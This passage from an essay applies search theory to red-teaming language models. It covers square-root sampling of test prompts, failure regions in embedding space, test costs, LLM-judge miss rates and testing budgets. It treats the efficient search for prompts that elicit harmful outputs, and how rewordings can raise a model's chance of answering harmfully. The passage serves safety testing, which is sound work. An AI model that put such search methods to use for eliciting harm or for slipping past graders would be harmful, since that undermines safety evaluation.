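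Korman and Rodeh also give a version for searchers with hardly any memory. In phase t, each searcher makes two random draws from the first k·t boxes on the list. This takes at most 2 + 4T rounds on average, where T is the mean for a coordinated group. That bound holds for every prior, while the square-root rule can be slower by a factor that grows with ln N. The square-root rule may still be the better choice for a moderate number of cells. In the 1,010-cell example with looks that never miss, ten coordinated testers need 6 rounds on average and ten independent square-root testers need 17, while the low-memory plan is guaranteed to need at most 26.

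Attackers who guess passwords with a network of hijacked computers face an extreme form of the problem. Merhav and Cohen (2018), in *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute–Force Attacks*, describe machines that cannot synchronise, cannot store an enormous list and do not know which of the others are still running. They proved that, as passwords get longer, the number of random guesses needed can grow at the same exponential rate as with the best ordered list, even with no record of earlier guesses. The same holds for Buck and Wiedemann's combined features, where the ratio between the two searches grew far more slowly than the searches themselves. But a factor of five or ten in the number of tests can still matter a great deal to whoever pays for them.

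Sometimes the tester cannot choose the next test. A tester who uses a language model to write test prompts may be able to request more prompts about chemistry but not fix which cell comes next. Press mentions a related case, in which the possible paths through a probabilistic model are too numerous to list but easy to draw one at a time. If the tester can shift the overall mix of draws but not their order, fixed sampling is the natural description of the search, and the square root is the mix to aim for.

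Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* adds that sampling without memory allows simpler algorithms, and gives an example from training language models. To avoid summing over the whole vocabulary, engineers sample words, but sampling them as often as they occur in text produces too many words like "the" and "an". They therefore raise the frequencies to a power below 1, and a power of about one half tends to work best in practice. The engineers found this number by trial and error, but the square-root rule may explain why it works.

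If prompts take little work to write but a lot to run and grade, a tester can recover much of the benefit of memory by sorting each prompt into its cell before running it and discarding those from cells that have had enough tests. This works only if the tester can tell which cell a prompt belongs to. When the cells depend on something hard to judge from the prompt, such as whether the model will take a scenario for a real situation or a test, the tester cannot recognise repeats and the count of tests per cell is unreliable.

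## Does the rule hold when failures are small regions of input space?

A model that fails on one wording of a request will often fail on similar wordings, so a tester only has to come close. Separate boxes don't capture this similarity, so Snider replaces them with a continuous space. A test succeeds if it lands within a distance R of the target, so the target is the centre of a failure region with radius R.

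The prior and the test distribution are now densities, p(x) and q(x). Let h(x) be the chance that one test lands within R of the point x, which is the integral of q over that neighbourhood. A target at x takes 1/h(x) tests on average, so the mean search time is

T(q) = ∫ p(x)/h(x) dx

As in the proof for separate cells, suppose the tester moves a small share of tests, ε, to the point y. This raises h by ε at every point within R of y, and T falls by ε times

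∫ p(x)/h(x)² dx, taken over all x within R of y

For the best test distribution, this integral has the same value at every y where the tester tests. Snider concludes that the integrand must be constant too, which makes h(x) proportional to √p(x). When R is small, q hardly changes within a neighbourhood, so h(x) is roughly q(x) times the neighbourhood's size v, which is 2R on a line and πR² on a plane. The test density q is then proportional to √p in any number of dimensions.

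For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior with spread σ, Snider finds that the best test distribution is also roughly bell-shaped, with spread

√2·√(σ² − R²/π²)

For small R this is 1.41σ, and at R = σ it is still 1.34σ. Snider checked the formula by computing the best bell-shaped distribution numerically, and the results agreed well. The formula breaks down when R exceeds πσ, but at that size a single test at the centre almost always finds the target.

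The square-root rule spreads tests more widely than proportional sampling, which greatly reduces the average number needed. With R = 0.1σ on a line, the square-root rule needs 25 tests on average and proportional sampling needs 247. Proportional sampling finds a target at the centre sooner, in 13 tests rather than 18, but it takes about 1,100 tests to find one 3σ out, compared with about 170 under the square-root rule. On a plane, the means are 800 for the square-root rule and about 106,000 for proportional sampling. Sampling evenly is impossible here because the space is infinite.

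### A gap in the derivation

Snider's inference from a constant integral to a constant integrand is not always valid. On a line, a non-constant integrand that repeats with period 2R also has the same integral over every window of width 2R.

Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere on a stretch of length 3R. The best plan tosses a coin for each test to choose between two points, each a distance R from one end. Both points cover the middle third, so one test finds a target there. A target in either outer third takes two tests on average, so the overall mean is 5/3. Because the prior is flat, Snider's condition would require the same hit chance everywhere, but the best plan has a hit chance of 1 in the middle third and 1/2 in the outer thirds.

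The condition can also be impossible to meet, because q must not be negative and must add up to 1. Windows centred at x, x ± 2R, x ± 4R and so on cover the whole line without overlapping, so the values of h at those points add up to 1 for every x. If h were proportional to √p, the values of √p at those points would also have the same sum for every x. For a bell-shaped prior, that sum varies by about one part in 10,000 at R = σ and 17 percent at R = 2σ. The difficulty also appears in Snider's series for q, which contains a stretch of negative probability that moves further out with each added term.

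The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality repairs most of the damage. Every test point lies within R of a set of points of size v, so the integral of h is v, and the inequality gives

T(q) ≥ (∫√p(x) dx)² / v

This holds for every R and every test distribution, with equality only when h is proportional to √p. A test distribution that meets Snider's condition is therefore certain to be the best. If none exists, the bound still shows how much room there is for improvement. For a bell-shaped prior with R = 0.1σ, sampling by √p comes within 0.3 percent of the bound in any number of dimensions. (Kuśmierz and colleagues print the minimum without the division by v. On a line that leaves a length, not a number of tests.)

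### When one test covers a wide area

If R is large, tests close together cover much of the same ground, so the best plan spaces them out. In Snider's simplest case, the target is equally likely to be anywhere on a stretch of length 4R. Two test points, at one quarter and three quarters of the way along, cover the stretch without overlap, and choosing between them by coin toss each time finds the target in two tests on average. The square-root rule would instead sample evenly along the stretch, since the square root of a flat prior is flat. That takes 2.39 tests on average, because tests near the ends partly cover ground where the target can't be.

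The most likely point can even be a poor place to test. Snider constructs a prior with a single peak at zero, spread over roughly the range from −6 to 6, with R = 3. The best test distribution has two peaks, at −3 and 3. Tests at these two points each cover half the range, while a test at zero covers the middle and leaves both ends for later tests.

Kuzuoka (2020), in *Asynchronous Guessing Subject to Distortion*, gives a more general way to handle wide tests. The motivating example is an attacker who must present something close enough to a stored fingerprint or other biometric record. Kuzuoka divides the possible targets into tiles by assigning each target to a test point that would find it, then applies the square-root rule to the tiles' probabilities. For a suitable division, the mean search time is at most (Σ√P)², where P is the probability of a tile. The proof does not need R to be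 small and works with any measure of distance.

The result gives an upper limit, because a test may also find targets in neighbouring tiles. On the stretch of length 3R, tiles of length 2R and R give a limit of 1.94 tests, while the true minimum is 1.67. Kuzuoka also warns that the right division may be hard to find for long sequences, which would include prompts.

Snider's network simulations show how overlap changes the rule. When the searcher looks at a node, such as a web page, they also see every node that node links to. The target is equally likely to be at any node. In a network of one hub linked to five other nodes, the searcher should look only at the hub. One look there always reveals the target, even though the target is at the hub itself only one time in six.

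Under a simple version of the rule, a searcher looks at each node in proportion to the square root of its number of outgoing links plus one, but in the hub example this wastes looks on the outer nodes. Snider therefore starts from the square root and removes a node whenever doing so shortens the search, so each node gets either its square-root share or nothing. A separate simulation started from random shares and adjusted them step by step. It produced much the same pattern, with shares either falling towards zero or following the square root.

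| Network | Looks in proportion to links plus one | Square root or nothing | Best found by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives and nouns | 17.4 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Astrophysics co-authors | 6,200 | 1,420 | 1,220 |
| Nerve cells of a worm | 40.1 | 41.1 | 35.4 |

The figures are average search times. In the worm's nervous system, the square-root policy was no better than the proportional one, so it is a useful starting point but isn't guaranteed to do better. Snider concedes that working out which nodes to drop takes at least as much effort as checking every node once. That effort is only worthwhile for someone who will search the same network many times. A red team could be in that position if it ran the same scenarios on each new model and knew which scenarios made others redundant.

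### The effect of dimension

The square-root rule gives the best fixed sampling in ten dimensions as well as in one, but the best may still be hopeless. For a bell-shaped prior with spread σ in each of d directions, the lower bound is

(8πσ²)^(d/2) / v

where v is now the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius R.

| Dimensions | Mean tests, R = 0.1σ | Mean tests, R = σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.5 |
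| 2 | 800 | 8 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 million | 600 |
| 10 | 4 × 10^16 | 3.9 million |

(The last column gives the lower bound. Sampling by √p takes at most 28 percent longer.)

At a million tests a second, the ten-dimensional search with R = 0.1σ would take over 1,200 years. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of places a small region could be, whatever the choice of q. Press's comparison for bell-shaped priors showed that memory doesn't help much either. To bring the ten-dimensional mean down to 10,000 tests, R would have to be at least 1.8σ, which few people would call small because it is more than half the typical distance of the target from the centre of the prior.

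The search takes fewer tests if the failure depends on only a few of the dimensions, because what matters is how many conditions must coincide for the model to fail. Suppose a prompt has ten independent features, and the model fails whenever two of them are close to particular values, whatever the other eight are. With R = 0.1σ, the search then takes 800 tests, the same as in two dimensions. The tester doesn't need to know which two features matter, because drawing all ten by the square-root rule also draws each pair by it.

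### What software testers know about failure regions

Software testers have studied the shapes of failure regions for decades. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes three patterns. The inputs that cause failures form a compact cluster in a block pattern and a long, thin band in a strip pattern, and they are scattered in a point pattern. Blocks and strips seem to be more common than scattered points. A strip is the favourable case just described, because a failure that runs the whole length of one dimension does not depend on that dimension.

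Much of the evidence comes from numerical programs. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) cites Peter Bishop's 1993 study of control functions for nuclear reactors, in which virtually every fault produced failures in one connected region. A mistake in a branching condition, such as a wrong threshold, naturally has this effect because it sends a whole range of inputs down the wrong path. Language models have no such written thresholds, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them.

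If failures cluster, successes do too, so a test far from earlier successes is more likely to find a failure. In *adaptive random testing*, the tester therefore generates several candidate inputs at random and runs the one farthest from its nearest earlier test. Chen and colleagues report that, on 12 numerical programs with planted errors, this method usually needed 30 to 50 percent fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

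Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, proved that a tester who knows a failure region's size, shape and orientation, but not its location, can cut the mean number of tests by at most half compared with random testing with replacement. Merkel had reached the same limit in a 2005 doctoral thesis, *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*.

For a single region, the limit is the same as for boxes with an even prior. If the region fills a thousandth of the input space and is equally likely to be anywhere, each test adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the chance of having hit it. Finding the region therefore takes at least 500.5 tests on average, even if no two tests overlap, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Chen and colleagues describe the ideal plan as a regular grid of test points, run in any order.

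Adaptive random testing already comes close to the limit, so Chen and colleagues conclude that any large further gain must come from information about where the failures are. The prior supplies that information, and the savings from a good prior are not subject to the same limit, as the 1,010-cell example showed.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?*, argue that this method of spreading tests out is of little use in most situations without drastic improvements. They base this on experiments and a formal analysis of one-dimensional inputs. The tester must compare each new candidate with all earlier tests, so the number of comparisons grows with every test. That matters less for language models, where running and grading a test usually takes far longer than measuring a distance.

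### What counts as distance between two prompts?

Snider's result requires a measure of distance between inputs, and text has no obvious one. Chen and colleagues say that, in testing, the closer two inputs are, the more likely they should be to trigger the same failure. They propose listing the features that affect a program's behaviour and counting how many differ between two inputs. For prompts, the features could be topic, language and tone. Two polite chemistry questions, one in French and one in Thai, would then be at distance 1.

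The usual alternative is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings often have thousands of dimensions, but real texts occupy far fewer. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated how many dimensions 10,000 Wikipedia passages occupy. They used the ratio of the distances from each passage to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which depends on the number of dimensions. The estimates ran from about 11 to 81, depending on the embedding model and its instructions. The ten dimensions in the table above are therefore at the optimistic end.

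Staying close to one text does not solve the problem. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports dimension estimates for machine-written variations on a single medical text. With one model, the estimates ranged from 4 to 32 and tended to rise as the model wrote more freely. Even in four dimensions, a search with R = 0.1σ takes 1.3 million tests. However, these studies measure how texts vary, and a failure may depend on fewer dimensions.

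Much of the evidence on whether nearby embeddings lead to similar behaviour comes from *routing*, the task of sending each question to the language model likely to answer it best. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that similar questions tend to suit the same models, so a router that only looks up a question's nearest neighbours does well. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), such a router predicts which models will answer correctly about as well as trained routers do.

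A question's nearest neighbours are much less informative when the question is of a new kind. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) held out each family of questions in turn and found the nearest neighbours of its questions among the remaining families. On average, about 80 percent of these neighbours came from a single family, which was rarely the most useful one for choosing a model. Routing by neighbours did no better than sending every question to one good model. This is a bad sign for red teams, since a rare failure may well lie among prompts unlike any the testers have tried.

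The choice of distance measure can determine whether spreading the tests out helps. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) applied a form of adaptive random testing to 46 prompt templates. With a distance based on file compression, which treats two texts as close if they compress well together, failures turned up earlier than in random order, by 7 percent on average on a standard score. Sentence embeddings gave no significant gain overall. They helped on classifying encyclopedia-style descriptions, scoring 67 against 50 for random order, but hurt on counting objects in a list, scoring 26 against 51, probably because counting errors depend more on the list's form than on its meaning.

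A better distance measure may be available only after the search. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes grouping failures by embedding the error together with the prompt, which puts similar mistakes close together, but a tester who hasn't found the failure yet has no error to embed. The right R may also differ between models. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped the weaknesses of several language models and found a broad plateau in one and separate patches in another.

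### How the division into cells changes the answer

Given these difficulties, a red team may prefer to go back to dividing inputs into cells, such as topics or scenario templates. But the shares that the square-root rule assigns depend on how the team defines those cells.

In the coding-assistant example, the square-root rule gave password handling 31 percent of the tests. Suppose a colleague divides password handling, which has a probability of 0.64, into sixteen equally likely subtypes, such as resets and storage. All 25 cells then have a probability of 0.04, so the rule samples them evenly. Password handling's share of the tests roughly doubles to 64 percent, even though the beliefs about passwords haven't changed.

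The best share depends on the size of the failure region. If the failure affects only one subtype, such as resets, the finer division is correct and 64 percent is the best share. If it affects all password tasks, any password test can reveal it, so the sixteen cells should be counted as one. A 64 percent share is then proportional sampling, and the mean search time rises from 6.76 tests back to 10.

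A cell should therefore be about as large as the failure region the team expects to find. R plays this role in the continuous version. A team that is unsure of the size can keep any division if it adjusts the hit probabilities. If it splits a cell into sixteen parts and a test in the right part is sixteen times as likely to hit, the rule based on p/s gives the parts together exactly the share the whole cell had. The same formula covers failure regions of unequal size.

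Combining features into cells brings back the problem of dimension. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes test prompts by their content, style and deliberate flaws, such as missing words. Eight features gave 5,600 combinations in a test of chatbot safety. Thirteen gave 11.7 million for an in-car navigation assistant, and eighteen gave 1.87 billion for an assistant that operates a car's windows and lights. A typical test run had about 900 prompts, so even the chatbot safety test had about six cells for every prompt.

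As in the continuous case, the chance of finding a failure depends heavily on how many features matter to it. If the model fails on one particular pair of values of two features with five values each, one in 25 uniformly sampled prompts will trigger the failure, even if the prompts have sixteen other features. If all eighteen features must take particular values, a red team that samples prompts at random has practically no chance of finding the failure, unless its prior already favors that combination.

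## What if some failures are harder to hit, or some tests cost more?

A chatbot answers a question in seconds, while an agent scenario may run for an hour. A failure that needs one odd word in the prompt is far easier to hit than one that needs six conditions at once. A tester who knows about such differences should adjust the shares of tests to account for them.

Let c_i be the cost of a test in cell i, in money, time or computing power. A test then costs Σ q_i·c_i on average. As before, a failure in cell i takes 1/(q_i·s_i) tests on average to find. The expected cost of the search is the average cost of a test times the average number of tests:

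(Σ q_i·c_i)·(Σ p_i/(q_i·s_i))

(Multiplying the two averages is valid because the tester draws every test independently and can't foresee which one will end the search.) The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again gives the minimum. With √(q_i·c_i) as one list and √(p_i/(q_i·s_i)) as the other, q cancels from the products, and the expected cost can't fall below (Σ√(p_i·c_i/s_i))². The tester reaches this minimum by making

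q_i proportional to √(p_i/(c_i·s_i))

With equal costs, this is the √(p/s) rule that Press gives. *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) uses the same inequality to prove this equal-cost version for searches such as a customs inspection of containers on a ship.

Compared with an otherwise identical cell, a cell with a quarter of the hit probability gets twice as many tests. A cell whose tests cost four times as much gets half as many, but still takes up twice as much of the budget.

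The tester can also use the minimum to choose between methods of testing a cell. Each cell adds √(p_i·c_i/s_i) to the sum, so the best method for a cell is the one with the lowest c/s, whatever the tester does in other cells. A test that costs twice as much is worthwhile only if its hit probability is more than twice as high.

### A worked example with five cells

Suppose all tests cost the same, but the hit probability falls from one in a hundred in cell A to one in ten thousand in cell E.

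| Cell | Prior | Hit probability | p/s | Share under √p | Share under √(p/s) | Mean wait under √p | Mean wait under √(p/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.01 | 36 | 28.4% | 9.4% | 352 | 1,067 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.005 | 64 | 26.8% | 12.5% | 747 | 1,600 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 100 | 18.9% | 15.6% | 3,300 | 4,000 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 400 | 16.4% | 31.25% | 20,300 | 10,700 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 400 | 9.5% | 31.25% | 105,600 | 32,000 |

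The square roots of p/s are 6, 8, 10, 20 and 20. They add up to 64, so the shortest mean search time is 64², or 4,096 tests. Sampling evenly takes 5,000 tests on average, the bare √p rule takes 7,557 and proportional sampling takes 14,258.

The bare square-root rule therefore needs about 50 percent more tests on average than an even split, which uses no information. It gives cell E few tests because the failure is unlikely to be there. But a failure in E is so hard to hit that E contributes 4,224 of the 7,557 tests in the mean, even though it has only 4 percent of the probability.

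The bare rule goes wrong when the likely cells are also the easiest to hit. If hit probabilities are exactly proportional to the prior, p/s is the same everywhere and uniform sampling is best. A red team could easily be in this position if it bases its prior on past incidents, because those are failures people have found, and people find the easy ones first.

Differences in cost also change the best shares. Suppose a person has to review every test in cell E, which makes those tests four times as expensive. The best share for E falls from 31 to 19 percent of the tests, though these still take 48 percent of the budget. The expected cost is 7,056 units, compared with 7,936 if the tester keeps the old shares. The search takes more tests on average, 4,536 instead of 4,096, but costs less because a smaller share of them are in E.

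### Away from the lamppost

Press remarks that the √(p/s) rule sends more samples to the cases that are hard to detect, unlike the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. A searcher who spends little time in the dark will need a very long time to find a target that is there.

The advice depends on fixed sampling. A tester who remembers earlier tests should start under the lamppost, because the best search with memory always picks the test most likely to succeed. After m_i unsuccessful tests in each cell i, as Hoogstrate and Klaassen show, that is a test in the cell with the largest value of

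p_i·(1 − s_i)^(m_i)·s_i

A high hit probability makes a cell more valuable to test at first, but misses then lower that value fastest in the cells where failures are easiest to hit. In the five-cell example, this plan runs about the first 80 tests in cell A and doesn't try cell E until about test 11,800. Its mean search time is about 2,600 tests.

The fixed sampler can't shift its tests in this way, so it has to test the hard cells more often from the start. Memory saves more than a third of the tests here, even though every hit probability is at most one in a hundred. When hit probabilities are small but equal, as in the 1,010-cell example, memory saves slightly less.

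### What the hit probability contains

The hit probability of a language-model test is the product of four factors: the share of the cell that the failure region fills, how often test prompts land in that region compared with an even spread, how often the model fails on those prompts, and how often the grader detects the failure. Suppose the region fills a thousandth of the cell, and the test prompts land in it half as often as evenly spread prompts would. The model fails on these prompts one time in ten, and the grader detects 80 percent of the failures. The hit probability is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or one in 25,000.

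The size of the region depends mainly on how many conditions must coincide, while coverage depends on the person or program that writes the prompts. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, against testing each harmful behaviour with one standard wording. If a failure occurs only with wordings that the writer never produces, its hit probability is zero, so no share of tests will find it. A tester who follows the √(p/s) rule and keeps adding tests to a cell with such a failure is wasting them.

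A prompt writer that favours some cells over others is less of a problem, because the tester can correct for it. Hoogstrate and Klaassen separate the chance that an item comes to an inspector's attention from the chance that the inspector then examines it. The best chance of examination is proportional to √(p/s) divided by the chance of attention, so frequent flyers, who come to attention more often, should face fewer checks per trip. If a program writes equally many prompts for every cell in the five-cell example, the tester can get the best shares by running all the prompts for D and E, half of those for C, 40 percent of those for B and 30 percent of those for A.

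Because of the model's own randomness, the same prompt can produce a harmless output one time and a harmful one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Before grading, the hit probability is the average elicitation probability of the prompts the writer produces for the cell containing the failure. A few prompts may account for most of that average, since Jones and colleagues find that risk is often concentrated in the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

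In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of answering harmfully, but the chance was 28 percent for the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer.

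Repeating the original question would take nearly 8 million tests on average, while picking one of the 26 wordings at random for each test would take fewer than 100, even if the other 24 rewordings never worked. In such a case, varying the wording reduces the number of tests far more than any change in how they are divided among cells.

### Graders that miss failures

The grader is often another language model, called an *LLM judge*. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge's verdicts with those of human experts on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 violations, mostly subtle ones, or about 13 percent of the actual violations. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6 percent because it divides by all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. In a similar check in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026),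 the judge caught 76 percent of the failures that a human grader found.

A judge's misses change the best shares only if the miss rate differs between cells, and it probably does. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same responses in six languages. Most judges gave more consistent safety verdicts across languages on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge rated most of the advice unsafe, while the others were much more lenient. Without human verdicts, these results can't show which judge was right, but they suggest that the hit probability for bad financial advice depends heavily on the choice of judge.

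Some judges tend to miss violations, which particularly harms a search for rare failures. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, had about twenty misses for every false alarm under one set of instructions, and about five when the instructions included examples. A judge's safety filter also kept some responses from being scored, disproportionately those that broke the rules.

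A judge's record on ordinary outputs may also be a poor guide to its performance on the outputs of an attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance on adversarial tests. Attacks can produce garbled text unlike anything the judges were trained to recognise. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's miss rate on outputs from the same prompt writer that the search will use.

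The same paper found that much of the apparent success of some popular attacks came from false alarms. Hoogstrate and Klaassen leave false alarms out of their model, but a tester can include the cost of checking them in the cost of each test. If running a test costs 1 unit, checking an alarm costs 100, and 4 percent of harmless outputs in a cell raise an alarm, the average test in that cell costs about 5 units. The cell should then get about 45 percent as many tests as it would without false alarms.

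A better grader usually costs more, and the ratio c/s shows when it is worth the money. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a simple search for telltale phrases missed most of the unsafe responses. An LLM judge agreed closely with human graders but needed more computing power. If the phrase search caught one failure in ten and the judge caught nine in ten, the judge would be the better choice unless it made the whole test more than nine times as expensive.

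### When the tester doesn't know the hit probability

A team can measure its costs and estimate a judge's miss rate from a human-labelled sample, but it can't measure the size of a failure region before finding it. The square root makes moderate errors in these estimates fairly harmless. If the ratio of estimated to true values varies across cells by no more than a factor of ten, the mean search time is at most 37 percent above the minimum. If the ratio varies by a factor of a hundred, the mean search time can be three times the minimum. Both limits come from Kantorovich's inequality, which bounds how much the two sides of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality can differ. Errors in the prior can increase the search time further.

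The tester often has a range of possible values for s, the hit probability in a cell, instead of one estimate. The formula for mean search time contains 1/s, so the correct replacement is the average of 1/s, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of s. Suppose the tester thinks s is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.000001. If every test goes to that cell, the average wait is half of 100 plus half of a million, or about 500,000 tests. Dividing 1 by the average of s, which is about 0.005, would give only 200.

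Averaging s itself is right only if the hit probability varies from one test to the next, as it does when the tester draws a new wording each time. But a failure region stays the same size throughout the search, so if it is tiny, every test in the cell has a low chance of hitting it.

This kind of doubt can dominate the test plan. If the even bet applies to cell A in the five-cell example, the rule raises A's share from 9.4 to 88 percent, and nearly all the extra effort goes to a tiny region that may not exist. The waits for failures in the other four cells become 7.5 times as long, and the mean search time rises from 4,096 tests to about 233,000.

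The mean search time can even be infinite. This happens for every test distribution if the tester thinks every hit probability s between 0 and 1 is equally likely, because the average of 1/s is then infinite. In that case, the tester can't use the mean to choose between distributions. In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, a reply to Press, Meng (2012) objects more broadly that an expected search time is inherently sensitive to extreme events.

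In practice, a team can decide in advance on the smallest hit probability worth pursuing. If it drops the one-in-a-million case, cell A keeps a probability of 0.18, with a hit probability of 0.01, and A's best share falls from 88 percent to 7 percent. A team with 10,000 tests gives up little, because even running all of them in A would give it only a 1 percent chance of hitting the tiny region. But a widely used model could still produce such a failure many times a day.

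Keeping a record of earlier tests also helps, because misses are evidence about the hit probability. Hoogstrate and Klaassen note that a searcher who has only estimates of p and s should update both after an unsuccessful inspection. After 500 misses in cell A, a failure there is about 150 times as likely to be in a tiny region as in a large one. A tester who uses this information would turn to the other cells and would not search seriously for the tiny region until after about 56,000 tests. The fixed sampler would have spent about 49,000 of those tests in cell A.

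## Is the rule right with several failures, a limited budget or a rate to estimate?

So far the tester's only goal has been to find one failure in as few tests as possible on average. That suits a reviewer who only has to decide whether to block a release, but many red teams have other goals or constraints. A developer about to patch a model wants to find all its failures, a contractor may have money for only a fixed number of tests, and a safety report may have to include a failure rate.

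The best share of tests for each cell depends heavily on the goal. Suppose users send the same number of requests to cells A and B, and a test hits a failure one time in 100 in A and one time in 10,000 in B.

| Goal | Best split of tests, A to B |
|---|---|
| Find both failures with the lowest average delay | 1 to 10 |
| Find either failure as soon as possible | All in A |
| Have the best chance of finding a single failure, equally likely to be in A or B, with 400 tests | All in A |
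| The same with 10,000 tests | 1 to 17 |
| Estimate the overall failure rate | 10 to 1 |

### Finding every failure

Suppose the tester keeps testing after the first discovery and wants the average failure to come to light as early as possible. Let n_i be the expected number of failures in cell i. Each of them takes 1/(q_i·s_i) tests on average to find, regardless of what other failures the model has, so the expected total of all the waits is

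Σ n_i/(q_i·s_i)

This is the sum from the one-failure problem with n in place of p, so the square-root rule still holds. p_i now means the share of all failures that the tester expects to be in cell i. The failures don't have to be independent, because expected values add even when events are dependent.

To account for severity, suppose a failure in cell i does harm w_i for each test run before it is found. The tester should then make q_i proportional to √(w_i·p_i/s_i). In the coding-assistant example, password handling got four times as many tests as any other task type. If password failures are also nine times as harmful as the others, password handling should get twelve times as many, which raises its share of tests from 31 to 57 percent.

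A low average delay is not quite the same as finding the last failure soon. With one failure in A and one in B, the mean time until the tester has found both is

1/(q_A·s_A) + 1/(q_B·s_B) − 1/(q_A·s_A + q_B·s_B)

The square-root rule is close to the best split for finding both failures here. Its 1-to-10 split takes 11,100 tests on average, while the best split, which puts 5 percent of the tests in A instead of 9 percent, takes about 10,850.

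### Finding any one of several

If the tester knows that every cell contains failures and at what rate f_i, they should put every test in the cell with the highest rate. The chance that a test finds a failure is Σ q_i·f_i, a weighted average of the rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. In the A and B example, finding a failure this way takes 100 tests on average, compared with 1,000 for the 1-to-10 split.

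The answer changes if the tester isn't sure which cells contain a failure. Suppose two cells contain one independently, with probabilities a and b, and a single look at the right cell is certain to reveal it. If both cells contain a failure, the first look succeeds whatever the shares are. The shares matter only when exactly one cell contains a failure, so the tester has to minimise

a(1 − b)/q_1 + b(1 − a)/q_2

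The best ratio follows as before:

q_1/q_2 = √( [a/(1 − a)] / [b/(1 − b)] )

The quantity a/(1 − a) is the odds that the first cell contains a failure, so the best ratio is the square root of the odds ratio. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the odds are 9 and 1, and the tester should look in the first cell three times as often. Using the square roots of the probabilities instead would give a ratio of 1.34. When there is at least one failure, the tester needs an average of 1.32 looks with the odds-based shares and 1.42 with the probability-based shares.

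Using odds instead of probabilities favours the likelier cell more strongly because the second cell matters only when the first is empty, which happens one time in ten. If both probabilities are small, the odds almost equal the probabilities, so the result is close to that of the ordinary square-root rule. For example, with probabilities of 1 percent and 0.25 percent, both versions give a ratio of about 2.

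With more cells there is no equally simple formula, but the shift towards likely cells can be large. Suppose ten cells each have a 50 percent chance of containing a failure and 1,000 cells each have a 0.05 percent chance, all independently. The square-root rule would put 24 percent of the tests in the ten likely cells. The best share is about 72 percent, which cuts the mean search from about 10 tests to 4.4. At least one of the likely cells almost certainly contains a failure, so the tester loses little by testing the others less.

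The problem is more complicated when the searcher remembers past searches. For a single object, David Blackwell showed that the best search always opens the "most inviting" box, the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. In *Discrete Sequential Search for One of Many Objects*, Smith and Kimeldorf (1975) looked for the lowest-cost way to find at least one of a random number of objects. They found a simple solution when that number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with the case of no objects ruled out. They also proved that no other distribution has a solution of this form for all costs and hit probabilities. The Poisson case is easier because the numbers of objects in different boxes are independent, except that there must be at least one object in total.

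According to *Binomial Searching for a Random Number of Multinomially Hidden Objects*, a searcher trying to find every object should open the box with the largest (e^x − 1)/c, where x is the box's hit probability multiplied by its Poisson mean and c is the cost of a look. For finding just one object, the quantity to maximize is (1 − e^(−x))/c. If all looks cost the same, both quantities are largest for the box with the largest x, so a searcher with memory can follow the same order for both goals, but the A and B example shows that a fixed sampler can't.

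Outside the Poisson case, Assaf and Zamir (1985), in *Optimal Sequential Search*, allowed for uncertainty about how objects are distributed among the boxes. With one object, it is still best to search the most inviting box, but with several, the best strategy may be very different from the one for a known distribution. Assaf and Zamir (1987), in *Continuous and discrete search for one of many objects*, showed that always choosing the most inviting box is optimal for a random number of objects if the searcher can divide effort continuously. With separate looks, this rule can be suboptimal even with two boxes, contrary to a conjecture by Smith and Kimeldorf. Red-teaming is close to the continuous case when each test has a small chance of a hit, because each test is a small part of the effort a cell needs.

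### Working within a fixed budget

A team that can afford n tests wants the highest chance of finding the failure before they run out. De Guenin calls this the fundamental problem of search theory. Under fixed sampling, the chance is

Σ p_i·(1 − (1 − q_i·s_i)^n)
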